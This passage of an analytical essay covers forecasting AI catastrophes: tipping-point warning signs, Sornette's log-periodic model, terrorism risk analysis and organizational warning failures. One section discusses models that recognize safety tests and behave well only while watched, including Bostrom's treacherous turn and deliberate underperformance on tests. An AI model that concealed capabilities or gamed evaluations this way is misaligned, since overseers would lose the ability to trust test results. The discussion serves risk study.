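The claim that a separate mechanism could produce an AI catastrophe doesn't depend on the outlier test. Sornette and Ouillon give the example of hurricanes, which don't stand out above a power law for rainfall. Researchers still class them as dragon kings because they work differently from ordinary storms. A hurricane draws energy from warm seas and can sustain itself for weeks.

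Coupling may be the mechanism most relevant to AI. Sornette and Ouillon describe a computer simulation of blocks connected by springs and dragged across a rough surface. When the springs are loose, slips come in many sizes, but when they are stiff, the blocks tend to move together and some slips involve the whole system. Thousands of companies that run agents based on the same AI model could be coupled in a similar way, since one flaw would affect them all. Without waiting for a catastrophe, researchers can measure how often such systems fail together.

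Knowing what causes an event doesn't guarantee a warning before it happens. Sornette and Ouillon accept that some dragon kings may happen at random times. Forecasters could then estimate how often they occur, but not when the next one will.

### Critical slowing down

Near many tipping points, a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. This is critical slowing down. A simple model shows why it might serve as a warning. Let x be the system's distance from its normal state:

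next x = a × current x + a random shock

The number a is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step. It is also the autocorrelation, the correlation between one measurement and the next. As a approaches 1, the system's tendency to return to normal disappears.

| a | Steps needed to halve a disturbance | Variance of x, if the shocks have a variance of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
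| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

An observer who doesn't know where the tipping point is can look for rising autocorrelation and variance. Sornette and Ouillon list other signs, such as flickering between two states and distant parts of the system starting to change together.

The method needs a long series of regular measurements, a system that approaches its tipping point gradually, and shocks that stay roughly the same size. Its record is mixed. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, reviewed many case studies and found that most early warnings performed well in most of them. But *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) identifies a bias that could inflate such a record. If researchers study only systems that collapsed, some of those systems will have drifted toward collapse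 by chance, and the drift will look like slowing down even though no tipping point was near. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) found that the signal was of no practical use for anticipating the collapse of a honey bee colony.

False alarms are common even in good conditions. In the simulations in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), detectors set to catch 90% of transitions had false alarm rates of around 50%. Suppose an AI warning system was equally sensitive and also went off in half of the cases where no tipping point was near. If the chance of being near one was 5% beforehand, an alarm would raise it to

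(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. That might justify a closer look, but it would be weak grounds for anything drastic.

Rapid change can also shorten the warning time. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) reports an experiment on a heated device that can break into violent sound waves. The warning time shrank as the experimenters changed the conditions faster, following an inverse power law. If AI followed the same law with an exponent of 1, doubling the speed of progress would halve the warning time.

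### The log-periodic power law model

Critical slowing down gives no date, but Sornette's log-periodic power law model does. It describes growth that accelerates toward a critical time, with waves that come closer and closer together:

p(t) = A + B(tc − t)^m + C(tc − t)^m × cos(ω ln(tc − t) + φ)

- p(t) is the quantity at time t. For markets, it is usually the logarithm of a price.
- tc is the critical time, when the pattern has to end.
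- A is the level that p reaches at tc if m is positive.
- B sets the size and direction of the main trend.
- m sets the shape of the acceleration. If m is between 0 and 1 and B is negative, p stays finite but its slope becomes infinite at tc. If m is negative, p itself becomes infinite.
- C sets the size of the waves.
- ω sets how quickly the waves bunch together. The time left until tc shrinks by a factor of e^(2π/ω) from one peak to the next.
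- φ shifts the waves earlier or later.

With ω at 6.3, the factor is about 2.7. If one peak came 20 years before the critical time, the next three would come about 7.4, 2.7 and 1 year before it.

*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) lists many crashes that followed this pattern, including those on Wall Street in 1929 and 1987 and on the Nasdaq in 2000. A list of crashes can't show how often the pattern appears without one, so advance forecasts are better evidence. Sornette and Ouillon say that a June 2008 report by Sornette and others predicted the collapse in oil prices that began a month later.

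Other forecasts failed. Johansen and Sornette fitted an extended version of the model to 210 years of the Dow Jones stock index. It predicted that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The Dow ended 2020 at about 30,600, and it closed at 50,824 on November 30, 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Stocks wrap up negative November on a positive note*). Johansen and Sornette had warned that the extrapolation would become unreliable closer to the critical time, which they put at 2053. They had also discarded most of their fits because the parameters were implausible, so the result depends partly on the analyst's judgment.

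Watching many markets at once can also produce many false alarms. Runchey writes in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials* that Sornette's Financial Crisis Observatory checks 25,000 assets a day for these patterns. If only 1% showed the pattern by chance, there would be 250 false alarms.

### The critical dates of 2026 and 2052

Johansen and Sornette also used the model to date a turning point for civilization. They extended a 1960 calculation by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, published in *Doomsday*, in which world population would become infinite in 2026. Gibbs (2026) explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the exact date was a joke about von Foerster's birthday and that the real margin was five and a half years either way. The curve matched the real population until the 1990s, according to Shendruk (2026) in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. A singularity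 model can therefore fit the data for 30 years after its publication and still be wrong about future growth.

The newer estimate is 2052, give or take 10 years. Johansen and Sornette fitted the log-periodic model to eight versions of the population record, removing or adding a few points, and seven gave similar dates. The margin understates the uncertainty because it covers only small changes to the data. A second solution for the main data gave 2079, and a curve without waves gave 2078.

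They count the slowdown in population growth after 1970 as a sign that the transition has begun, arguing that friction and limited resources smooth out any real singularity. That may be right, but then both accelerating and slowing growth count in the model's favor. The data also end around 2000, so the date of 2052 is not based on any evidence about modern AI.

### Runchey's proposal for the time horizon

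Runchey suggests fitting the log-periodic model to the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The attraction is that a forecaster would have to say in advance what would prove the model wrong. Runchey names several such results:

- The fitted m falls outside the range from 0 to 1. METR's steady exponential corresponds to an m of 1.
- The data show no statistically significant waves of the predicted kind.
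- The critical date passes without a change of regime.

Competition is the proposed cause of the waves. AI companies might alternate between racing to release models and pausing to raise money, train new models and review safety, with each cycle shorter than the last. Evenly spaced releases would be evidence against this.

Runchey did not attempt the fit, because the model has seven parameters and METR's series is too short to estimate them with useful margins of error. This caution is justified. Johansen and Sornette considered it "quite impossible" to fit their extended version of the model, which has even more parameters, to a few hundred noisy points, and METR's series has far fewer. A log-periodic curve and a sum of S-curves fitted Jin and colleagues' counts of AI systems about equally well, which shows how easily a flexible formula can match a short record.

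An m below 1 would also be a weak result by itself, because it means only that growth is faster than exponential, which METR's shrinking doubling times already suggest. The waves would be a more demanding test. With m between 0 and 1, the model predicts a finite time horizon at the critical date and an infinite rate of growth. Runchey instead reads a successful fit as showing that the horizon would stop being a finite, meaningful number at that date.

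### AI as an amplifier of human conflict

In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Sandro Lera and Ke Wu argue that the main danger of AGI is what it would do to existing conflicts. Their account doesn't rely on a capability curve. Countries, companies and social groups have always pursued incompatible aims, but they have usually avoided collapse because decisions took time, institutions restrained them, and trouble in one area spread slowly to others. AGI would speed up decisions and connect more of the world's systems, so the same conflicts could turn into crises before anyone had time to adapt.

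Unlike recursive self-improvement, this mechanism could operate even if AI models stopped improving, as long as people kept handing them faster and more closely connected decisions. Monitoring only the speed of AI research would not detect it.

Sornette, Lera and Wu's main example of fast, coupled algorithms is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and then largely recovered in well under an hour. They blame high-frequency trading programs that reacted to one another within milliseconds. The official US investigation found that one large automated sell order started the crash and that the fast programs then amplified its effects. It also found that prices began to recover after an exchange automatically paused trading in a key contract for five seconds. This supports the argument that some friction is useful. But the losses were mostly reversible, and regulators could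 study the trades afterwards, which might not be true of a war or a pandemic.

Sornette, Lera and Wu recommend keeping such friction where it prevents runaway feedback. Examples include compulsory delays, several stages of approval for AI decisions with irreversible effects, and limits on how fast companies deploy AI in safety-critical fields. They also want researchers to develop early-warning indicators, similar to critical slowing down, for growing concentrations of power and loss of resilience. They don't say which quantities to measure or what level should cause alarm.

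Sornette, Lera and Wu expect a major change of regime around 2050, give or take 20 years, and cite the 2001 population study in support. The forecast therefore has the same weaknesses as that study, and a window from 2030 to 2070 is too wide to guide most decisions. It also doesn't specify a catastrophe, because they say the change could lead to a more sustainable order or to collapse, depending on how well institutions adapt.

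Sornette named three AI dragon kings in a 2026 interview with Hinssen, published in *Dragon Kings, AI and the Opportunity Hidden Inside Uncertainty*. The first is a stock market crash, which Sornette is certain will come soon but won't say when. The second is the economic payoff a decade or two later, when people find uses for the data centers and knowledge left over from the boom. The third is the change in humanity's place once people are no longer the most intelligent beings on the planet, which Sornette calls an acceleration rather than an apocalypse.

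Only the third could involve a catastrophe in the sense used here, and it is also the vaguest. The crash is easier to recognize, but the forecast is hard to score because it has no date. AI shares sold off in November 2026 and were recovering on December 1, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). That fall neither confirms nor refutes the prediction unless Sornette says how large a crash has to be.

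### Perrier's model of threshold crossings

Perrier's model links a tipping point to the size of the damage that follows. A control parameter, α, varies at random. While it stays below a critical value, αc, the system remains in a safe state and causes no damage. Above αc, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a harmful one. In Perrier's worked example, the damage Y then grows as a power of the distance past the threshold:

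Y = c(α − αc)^k

Here c and k are constants. If k is 2, a hundredfold increase in damage requires α to go ten times as far past the threshold. If going that far is a hundredth as likely, the damage has a heavy, power-law tail with an exponent of 1. If α follows a bell curve, large values are so rare that the damage has no power-law tail. The size of the worst outcomes therefore depends on how far α can go past the threshold, even though the threshold causes the jump.

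Perrier also allows for the opposite case, in which damage is greatest just past the threshold. In that case, even mild variation in α produces a heavy tail. The paper's main theorem mixes the two cases. It assumes that the distance needed for a given amount of damage shrinks to zero as the damage grows, but then derives a distance that increases. The link between thresholds and heavy tails is still plausible, but the theorem is not a reliable way to estimate the risk.

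Applying the model to AI requires deciding what α represents. Perrier suggests computing power, how independently a system acts, or the intensity of attacks on its safeguards, but does not choose among them. The critical value of α is equally uncertain, because the surest way to find it is to let α pass it.

### Candidate precursors for AI

Critical slowing down could still be a useful warning sign in the systems that AI puts under strain. Suppose a company's security team can fix 100 software flaws a week. If AI tools find 80 new ones a week, the team has 20 fixes a week to spare and can clear an unexpected batch of 100 in five weeks. At 90 new flaws a week, the same batch takes 10 weeks. At 98 it takes 50, and above 100 the backlog grows without limit. An increase from 80 to 90 new flaws a week is a rise of only an eighth, but it doubles the recovery time, so recovery time would give a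 clearer warning than the number of new flaws.

But if a new model raised the number from 80 to 120 in a month, the team would pass its limit before anyone measured a slowdown. A jump like the one in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws could have this effect.

The table lists measurements that could serve as precursors. None has a record of predicting AI catastrophes.

| Possible precursor | How it could give a false alarm | How it could miss the danger |
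|---|---|---|
| AI's contribution to the speed of AI research keeps rising, with chips and staff held steady. | Companies tune their models to the benchmarks. | Companies withhold the data, or the danger doesn't come from self-improvement. |
| The time between generations of models keeps falling. | Companies release smaller updates under new names. | The most capable models stay inside the company. |
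| Organizations take longer to recover from AI-related attacks and failures. | Better detection turns up harder cases. | Staff work overtime to keep recovery fast until they can't, or one large shock arrives without a build-up. |
| AI systems at different organizations fail together more often. | A power cut or network fault affects them all. | The systems act independently in normal times and fail together only under stress. |
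| People review fewer AI decisions, or spend less time on each. | The decisions are routine and the checks were unnecessary. | People still sign off but no longer read what they approve. |

Recovery times and joint failures look like the most promising of these, because both can be measured repeatedly in small incidents and the theory predicts how they should change. They would be most useful for AI-driven cyberattacks and the accumulating harms that Kasirzadeh describes. They would give little warning that a secretive group was about to start an AI-assisted pandemic, though hospitals' recovery times could show how badly an outbreak would strain them.

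Several simultaneous signals may be no stronger evidence than one. The Planetary Security Initiative (2025) notes that links between tipping points in climate systems can hide a real signal or carry it into a neighboring system that is not near a threshold. Similarly, an overloaded cloud provider could slow recovery at hundreds of otherwise healthy companies. Analysts would need to trace the signals to their causes before counting them separately.

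Researchers can estimate a warning sign's false alarm rate by applying it to past periods in which no catastrophe followed. A sign that would have gone off every year since 2022 is too sensitive to act on alone. It is much harder to estimate how often a sign would miss a real catastrophe. The best substitutes for real catastrophes are smaller breakdowns, such as cascading outages, in systems that work in a similar way.

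## Allowing for systems and people that hide what they can do

Methods built for earthquakes and floods assume that measuring something doesn't change it. AI can break this assumption because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, an attacker can study the defenses before choosing a target, and companies and states can keep their results secret. Risk analysts argued over a similar problem after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the US government began to estimate the risk of terrorism with methods designed for nuclear power plants.

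### Terrorists and fixed probabilities

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment of bioterrorism that covered 28 biological agents. It used an event tree, which splits a disaster into steps and gives each branch a probability. Engineers use event trees to estimate how often a reactor's parts might fail together. DHS treated terrorists' choices the same way, asking experts how likely a group was to pick each target or pathogen.

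A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the assessment in 2008 and recommended against using it. The committee argued that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Terrorists watch the defenses and adapt, so analysts should start from what terrorists want and can do, then work out what they would choose.

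*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) uses the September 11 attacks to illustrate the problem. It says that experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to its choosing airliners as weapons, and that multiplying the two would have made the risk look insignificant. The mistake is to treat the choices as random when the attackers looked for a combination that would work. Multiplying is not a mistake in itself, because any exact scenario is improbable.

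The invented pandemic estimate has the same weakness. It assumed that safeguards fail one time in 10, which could be an average over five AI models, four that fail 2.5% of the time and one that fails 40% of the time. Groups that found the weakest model would then succeed four times as often as groups that picked one at random. This would raise the rate from one pandemic in 1,000 years to one in 250, and improving the other four models would not lower it.

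Publishing an estimate can also make it wrong. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five attacks by likelihood. If the attackers avoid the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work, they will choose the middle one and the ranking will be wrong. If they instead try whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed, the ranking will come true because they followed it, and a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

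Keeping the estimate secret does not solve the problem. In Brown and Cox's main example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. A defender using a conventional analysis would expect the attacker to choose B, and so would guard heavily against B.

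But the attacker may investigate before choosing. An attacker who finds that B would fail switches to A. The table gives the expected deaths calculated from these numbers. Its last column assumes that the attacker can investigate both plans and prefers A when both would work.

| Defense | No research | Research on B | Research on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
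| Heavy against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Guarding heavily against B is best only if the attacker learns nothing. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out might prefer the light defense, because its worst expected result is 144,000 deaths, compared with 342,000 for the heavy defense. Choosing the action whose worst expected result is least bad is called robust optimization. Brown and Cox recommend it, along with building systems that are resilient, such as a power grid that recovers quickly whatever damaged it.

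By their own numbers, the attack succeeds 60% of the time without research and 72% of the time with research on both plans, because the attacker gives up only plans that would have failed. This counts against their suggestion that well-informed attackers could be less of a threat because they would call off attacks bound to fail. An AI model that helped attackers check their plans could therefore be dangerous even if it never suggested a new one.

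### The defense of probabilities

DHS (2008) commissioned a reply from the risk analysts Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt. They accept that attack probabilities depend on the defenses and change over time. They propose estimating the probabilities for the present defenses and reassessing them whenever the defenses change. Experts may also be able to rank attacks when they can't give absolute numbers. For instance, many would judge a radiological attack more likely than a nuclear one because it is easier to carry out. Of seven specialists DHS consulted, five agreed that event trees are useful for terrorism, and the other two wanted to add other methods. But the seven were judging event trees in general, and not all of them knew the 2006 assessment.

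That leaves a narrower dispute about whether analysts can reassess the probabilities correctly when attackers know more than they do. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) reply that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. Their earlier paper gives an invented record in which 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B attacks, so a defender would protect against type A. The attackers know something that the totals hide:

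| Attackers | Success with type A | Success with type B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 50% of 1,000 attempts | 91% of 11 attempts |
| Ordinary | 5% of 100 attempts | 10% of 1,000 attempts |

Both groups do about twice as well with type B. Type A looks more dangerous only because skilled attackers have nearly always used it. If the defender blocks type A and skilled attackers switch to type B, the success rate will rise. An AI developer who counts successful misuse by category could make the same mistake.

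Probabilities estimated under present conditions are still useful for describing the current danger, but they are much less reliable for choosing a defense, because that choice changes the conditions.

### Modeling the adversary

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, makes the attacker's response part of the calculation. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes several models of this sort. One has three stages:

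1. The defender invests in protection that the attacker can see, such as a stock of anthrax vaccine.
2. The attacker chooses whichever attack would now do the most damage.
3. The defender limits the damage, using only what it bought in the first stage.

The defender works out the attacker's best option under each possible investment, then picks the investment that makes that option least harmful. A government could use the same approach to divide money among safeguards on AI models, checks on DNA orders and hospital capacity.

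Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, list the drawbacks of game theory. It usually assumes that players know one another's beliefs, though adversaries hide theirs. It also assumes that opponents calculate perfectly, which people don't, and that they will choose the most damaging attack, which leads to expensive defenses. Some games have several equilibria (combinations of choices that no player would want to change alone), with no clear way to predict which will occur.

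Goals are also harder to establish for AI. The committee could cite a captured al-Qaeda training manual as evidence that the group wanted to cause as much damage as possible, but nobody has comparable evidence about the goals of an AI model that training has shaped in unintended ways.

Adversarial risk analysis, the alternative that Banks and colleagues favor, doesn't assume shared knowledge. Their example is a sealed-bid auction for a rare book. Daphne doesn't know what the book is worth to Apollo, how much money he has or how he decides on a bid. She assigns probabilities to the possibilities for each, calculates the bids he might make, and uses the results to choose her own. She can make a reasonable decision even if Apollo hides everything. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) applies the method to people who attack their own organization, whose position is somewhat like that of an AI agent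 with access to a company's systems.

The result is only as good as Daphne's model of Apollo. Banks and colleagues note that outside highly structured games such as chess, people rarely reason beyond "she thinks that I think", so a model of a human opponent can usually stop there. An AI may reason further.

### What a passed safety test is worth

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported both evaluation awareness and growing difficulty in overseeing AI systems (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026; Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it, but if a dangerous model does, passing the test is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

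Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much less. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before the test, and that a safe model passes 99% of the time. If a dangerous model passes only 20% of the time, the chance that a model which passed is dangerous is

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2%. If a dangerous model recognizes tests and passes 95% of the time, the answer is 9.6%, so the test has taught the developer almost nothing.

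| Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2% | 90% |
| 95% | 9.6% | 36% |
| 99% | 10% | 10% |

Failures in the second row are rare but still informative. A developer who dismisses one as a fluke ignores the best evidence the test can give.

Repeating the test helps less than it seems to. Suppose the developer thinks a dangerous model is equally likely to recognize the tests (and pass each one 95% of the time) or not recognize them (and pass each one 20% of the time). If each test is a separate chance to fail, the chance that the model is dangerous is still about 3.5% after ten passes, higher than the 2.2% left by a single pass when recognition is impossible. The early passes mostly rule out dangerous models that can't recognize tests and leave most of those that can.

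All of this depends on how often a dangerous model would pass the test, which is hard to measure. A developer could train a model to have a dangerous trait and see whether the test detects it, but a planted trait may be easier to find than one that nobody intended.

### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme case in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An excerpt, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes a hypothetical in which, for decades, smarter AI causes fewer accidents. Driverless cars crash less and military robots hit fewer civilians. Researchers then test a far more general system in isolation, find it cooperative, and release it. The system behaved well only because it was weak, and once it is strong enough to win, it acts on its real goals. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn and sums it up as "when dumb, smarter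 is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous".

The last row of the table in the Bayesian example shows this case. A dangerous model passes exactly as often as a safe one, so a pass leaves the estimate at 10%. Testers are then in the position of Taleb's turkey, because the good behavior they observe is not evidence of safety.

A treacherous turn need not involve deception. Bostrom also imagines an AI system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. It does this through useful work until it can implant electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain. A perfect lie detector would have found nothing wrong during testing, because the system's behavior was sincere and the dangerous option was not yet available to it.

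In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher compares Bostrom's argument about the treacherous turn to a theological argument. Some believers answer the problem of evil by saying that God may have reasons for suffering that people can't understand. Danaher argues that the treacherous turn similarly blocks the step from "this AI seems safe" to "this AI is safe". One possible conclusion is that the idea is absurd, since it resembles doubting that the sun will rise tomorrow. The other is that Bostrom isn't worried enough, because if an AI system could also hide its intelligence, a dangerous one might already exist, and people should stop AI research altogether.

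Danaher's dilemma is strongest if concealment is perfect. If a dangerous model would pass 95% of the time, good behavior is still weak evidence of safety. To argue that it would pass as often as a safe model, someone would have to claim that it recognizes every test and never makes a revealing mistake. That is a strong claim about a system early in its development, but less so about one far more capable than its testers.

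The treacherous turn also provides no evidence of danger. It explains why passing a test might not lower someone's estimate of the danger, whether they started at 10% or one in a million. The starting estimate needs separate support, such as an account of how training produces harmful goals.

### Unreleased models and state programs

People can hide capabilities more simply than systems can, by not publishing them. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and public measurements will lag by the same amount. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a six-month delay hides about a threefold increase. With a public record of 27 hours, the best internal model could have a time horizon of about 86 hours. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the same delay would hide less than a doubling, so secrecy matters more when progress is faster.

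A company can restrict access to a model without hiding what it can do. When Anthropic limited the use of Mythos Preview, it announced the model's capabilities, so forecasters could take them into account. Commercial secrecy about how models are improving, such as Anthropic's redaction of evidence from METR's study, does more harm to forecasts. Companies also have reasons to overstate their models' abilities, which may impress investors, and to understate them, which may help avoid regulation. Outsiders therefore can't correct for secrecy by always adjusting their estimates in the same direction.

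Once a company releases a model, others soon match its capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute found that recent open models, which anyone can download, did about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. This gives defenders a rough idea of how soon a skill will spread, but the gap is measured from the closed model's release, so it leaves out any time the company had the model before then.

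A state AI program may release nothing. The first atomic bombs, among the largest jumps in AI Impacts' study of past technologies, came from a secret program. They surprised most of the world but not the people who built them. A military AI program could surprise forecasters in the same way, even if insiders had seen its results improve smoothly.

Governments may also classify their assessments of danger to avoid helping attackers. Parnell and colleagues note that the 2006 bioterrorism assessment was originally secret, which kept most outside experts from checking it. When the National Research Council's committee got access, it found mathematical errors.

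### Evidence that is harder to hide

Concealment is seldom complete. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and concluded that a bomb project was under way. Large AI programs also leave traces, because they need chips, buildings, electricity and specialist staff. These traces are better evidence of a program's size than of what it has achieved.

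Some evidence about a model is also outside the model's control. Suppose a model has passed the sophisticated test, leaving the chance of danger at 9.6%, and the developer then applies a cruder check of this kind, such as whether training used less computing power than any model known to have the dangerous skill. If a safe model passes this check 90% of the time and a dangerous one 40%, a pass lowers the chance to 4.5%, a far larger drop than the sophisticated test produced. The computing-power limit would need regular updating, however, because better software lets developers get the same skill from less computing power.

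Another reply is that analysts can still study subjects that react to forecasts or hide information. Economists study markets, even though traders would sell earlier and move a crash if enough of them believed a published date for it. Analysts can also model auctions, where bidders conceal what they are willing to pay. But traders' reactions show up in prices, while a dangerous model's reaction to a test would show up as a good result.

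### What concealment does to the three readings

Concealment weakens the case for foreseeable trends the most. That case relies largely on tests that models could deliberately underperform on, and on models that companies choose to release. If models or companies hide capabilities, the measured curve is a lower limit, and a dangerous level could arrive before the forecast date. Trends in safety results are even less reliable, because scores could improve either because models are safer or because they are better at recognizing tests. Trends in chips and electricity use are more reliable, but they are less directly related to harm.

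Concealment weakens the dragon king reading's claim that catastrophes are predictable more than its claim about the mechanism behind them. Recursive self-improvement would be just as powerful in secret, but outsiders would lose the measurements that could reveal it. Concealment affects signs in the surrounding systems less, since a hospital's recovery time doesn't depend on what an AI model or its developer reveals.

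Concealment gives the black swan reading some support, because it makes surprise more likely for the public and for governments. But this support is limited. A secret that a company or an attacker keeps is an unknown known in Aven's terms. The possibility that a model behaves well only during tests is closer to a grey swan, because the warning has been published and planners can prepare for it. Concealment also makes the black swan reading harder to test. Defenders who say that every reassuring result could be a disguise need to name some other observation that would change their minds.

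## Turning warnings into action

Some dangers are concealed, but organizations also miss dangers that their own staff have seen. Scholars have studied this mostly in surprise attacks, where, according to the records, somebody usually had the right information beforehand. An AI disaster could likewise surprise the people in charge even if it followed from measured trends or visible feedback.

### Why organizations miss warnings

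*Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) studies Japan's attack on the US Pacific Fleet in December 1941. American intelligence could read secret Japanese codes, and Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves. But the signals pointing to Hawaii arrived among many more reports pointing elsewhere, which Wohlstetter calls noise. The signals became easy to pick out only after the attack. Ten days before it, Washington warned the army commander in Hawaii that war might be near. He prepared for sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together, which made them easier to guard but also easier to bomb. In the book's foreword, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling calls Pearl Harbor "a supremely ordinary blunder" by a very well-informed government.

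On Wohlstetter's account, investigators of an AI disaster would find the crucial warnings in test results and incident logs, among thousands of false alarms. Sorting the evidence better would help.

The political scientist Richard Betts (1978) is more pessimistic. He argues in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that leaders often dismiss correct estimates, and that fixing one mistake tends to cause another. Before the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, officials ignored fresh warning signs because finished analyses made war look unlikely. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, US officials relied too much on the latest raw reports. After the 1973 war, reformers in Israel proposed six changes to its intelligence services, but the United States had already tried a counterpart of each and had still failed to foresee the war.

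*Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) sums up Betts's view as the paradox that accurate signals always exist before a major failure, yet failures are inevitable. If the same holds for AI, a company with excellent monitoring will sometimes notice a danger, discuss it and carry on. "Inevitable" means only that some failures will occur, so reform could still make them rarer. A CIA-published review of Betts's later work warns that expecting "zero defects" gets in the way of useful reform.

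Richard Clarke, a former White House security official, and R.P. Eddy, who runs an intelligence firm, look instead at experts whom nobody believes, whom they call Cassandras after the princess in Greek myth. Clarke told Big Think that their 2017 book, *Warnings*, covers seven people whom events had proved right and seven whose predictions were still open. The second group includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher. In a commentary on AI published with the book, Clarke and Eddy report his view that AI far smarter than people could be five, forty or sixty years away, and that by the time anyone knew which, it would be too late to act.

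If Clarke and Eddy are right, an AI disaster would match a specific warning that a qualified person had given and officials had heard and dismissed. It is hard to know beforehand whom to believe. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) credits Clarke and Eddy with choosing good warnings to investigate but finds little explanation of how they did it. Studying people who turned out to be right also can't show how many equally qualified people gave similar warnings and were wrong.

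### The arithmetic of false alarms

Leaders have a respectable reason to ignore alarms, which is that most alarms about rare dangers are false. Suppose a company's monitor catches 90% of true precursors and wrongly flags 5% of quiet weeks, and that one week in 1,000 is truly dangerous. Over 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, the company can expect

1 × 0.90 = 0.9 true alarms

999 × 0.05 ≈ 50 false alarms

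There would be about 55 false alarms for each true one, so an alarm would have a 1.8% chance of being real. Staff would deal with two or three false alarms a year, and many would never see a real one.

False alarms also damage the credibility of whoever raises them. According to Betts, Israel's military command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October. No attack came in May, and the chief of staff, who had wrongly expected one, could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. Never raising the alarm is safer for a career. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every prediction of war, and reputedly said he had been wrong only twice.

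The best policy depends on the cost of a response and the harm from a miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause in AI training costs $10 million and always prevents the harm if the alarm is real. The company could raise the alarm threshold, so that the monitor catches 70% of true precursors and flags 0.5% of quiet weeks. Or it could keep the original threshold and run a second, independent check on each alarm, at $100,000 per check, that confirms 90% of true alarms and 5% of false ones.

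| Policy | Precursors acted on | Pauses in 1,000 weeks | Total cost if a miss costs $1 billion | Total cost if a miss costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never pause | 0% | 0 | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Pause at every alarm | 90% | 51 | $0.61 billion | $10.5 billion |
| Use the stricter threshold | 70% | 6 | $0.36 billion | $30.1 billion |
| Pause only if the second check agrees | 81% | 3 | $0.23 billion | $19 billion |

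For the smaller disaster, the second check is the cheapest policy. For the larger one, the company should pause at every alarm, even though about 50 of the 51 pauses would be unnecessary. Pausing at every alarm becomes the better choice once a miss costs more than about $5.2 billion, or roughly 520 times as much as a pause. Making pauses cheaper would therefore justify this policy for smaller disasters too.

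The second check is much less useful if it tends to make the same mistakes as the monitor. If both read the same logs and the check confirmed half of the false alarms, the company would pause about 26 times instead of three. Checking also takes time. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which applies a mathematical model to Pearl Harbor, treats the analyst's problem as a choice between raising the alarm now and waiting to learn more. Waiting is riskier with AI agents, which can do serious damage within hours.

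The ratio of 55 to one also assumes that the danger stays constant. If more capable models made one week in 100 dangerous, the same monitor would give 5.5 false alarms for each true one. A team that had learned to ignore the monitor in safer years would then be ignoring alarms that were much more likely to be true.

### Fire alarms and warning shots

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that no event would persuade everyone that AGI was close and that it was time to act. He starts from a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, in which smoke slowly filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but a student with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

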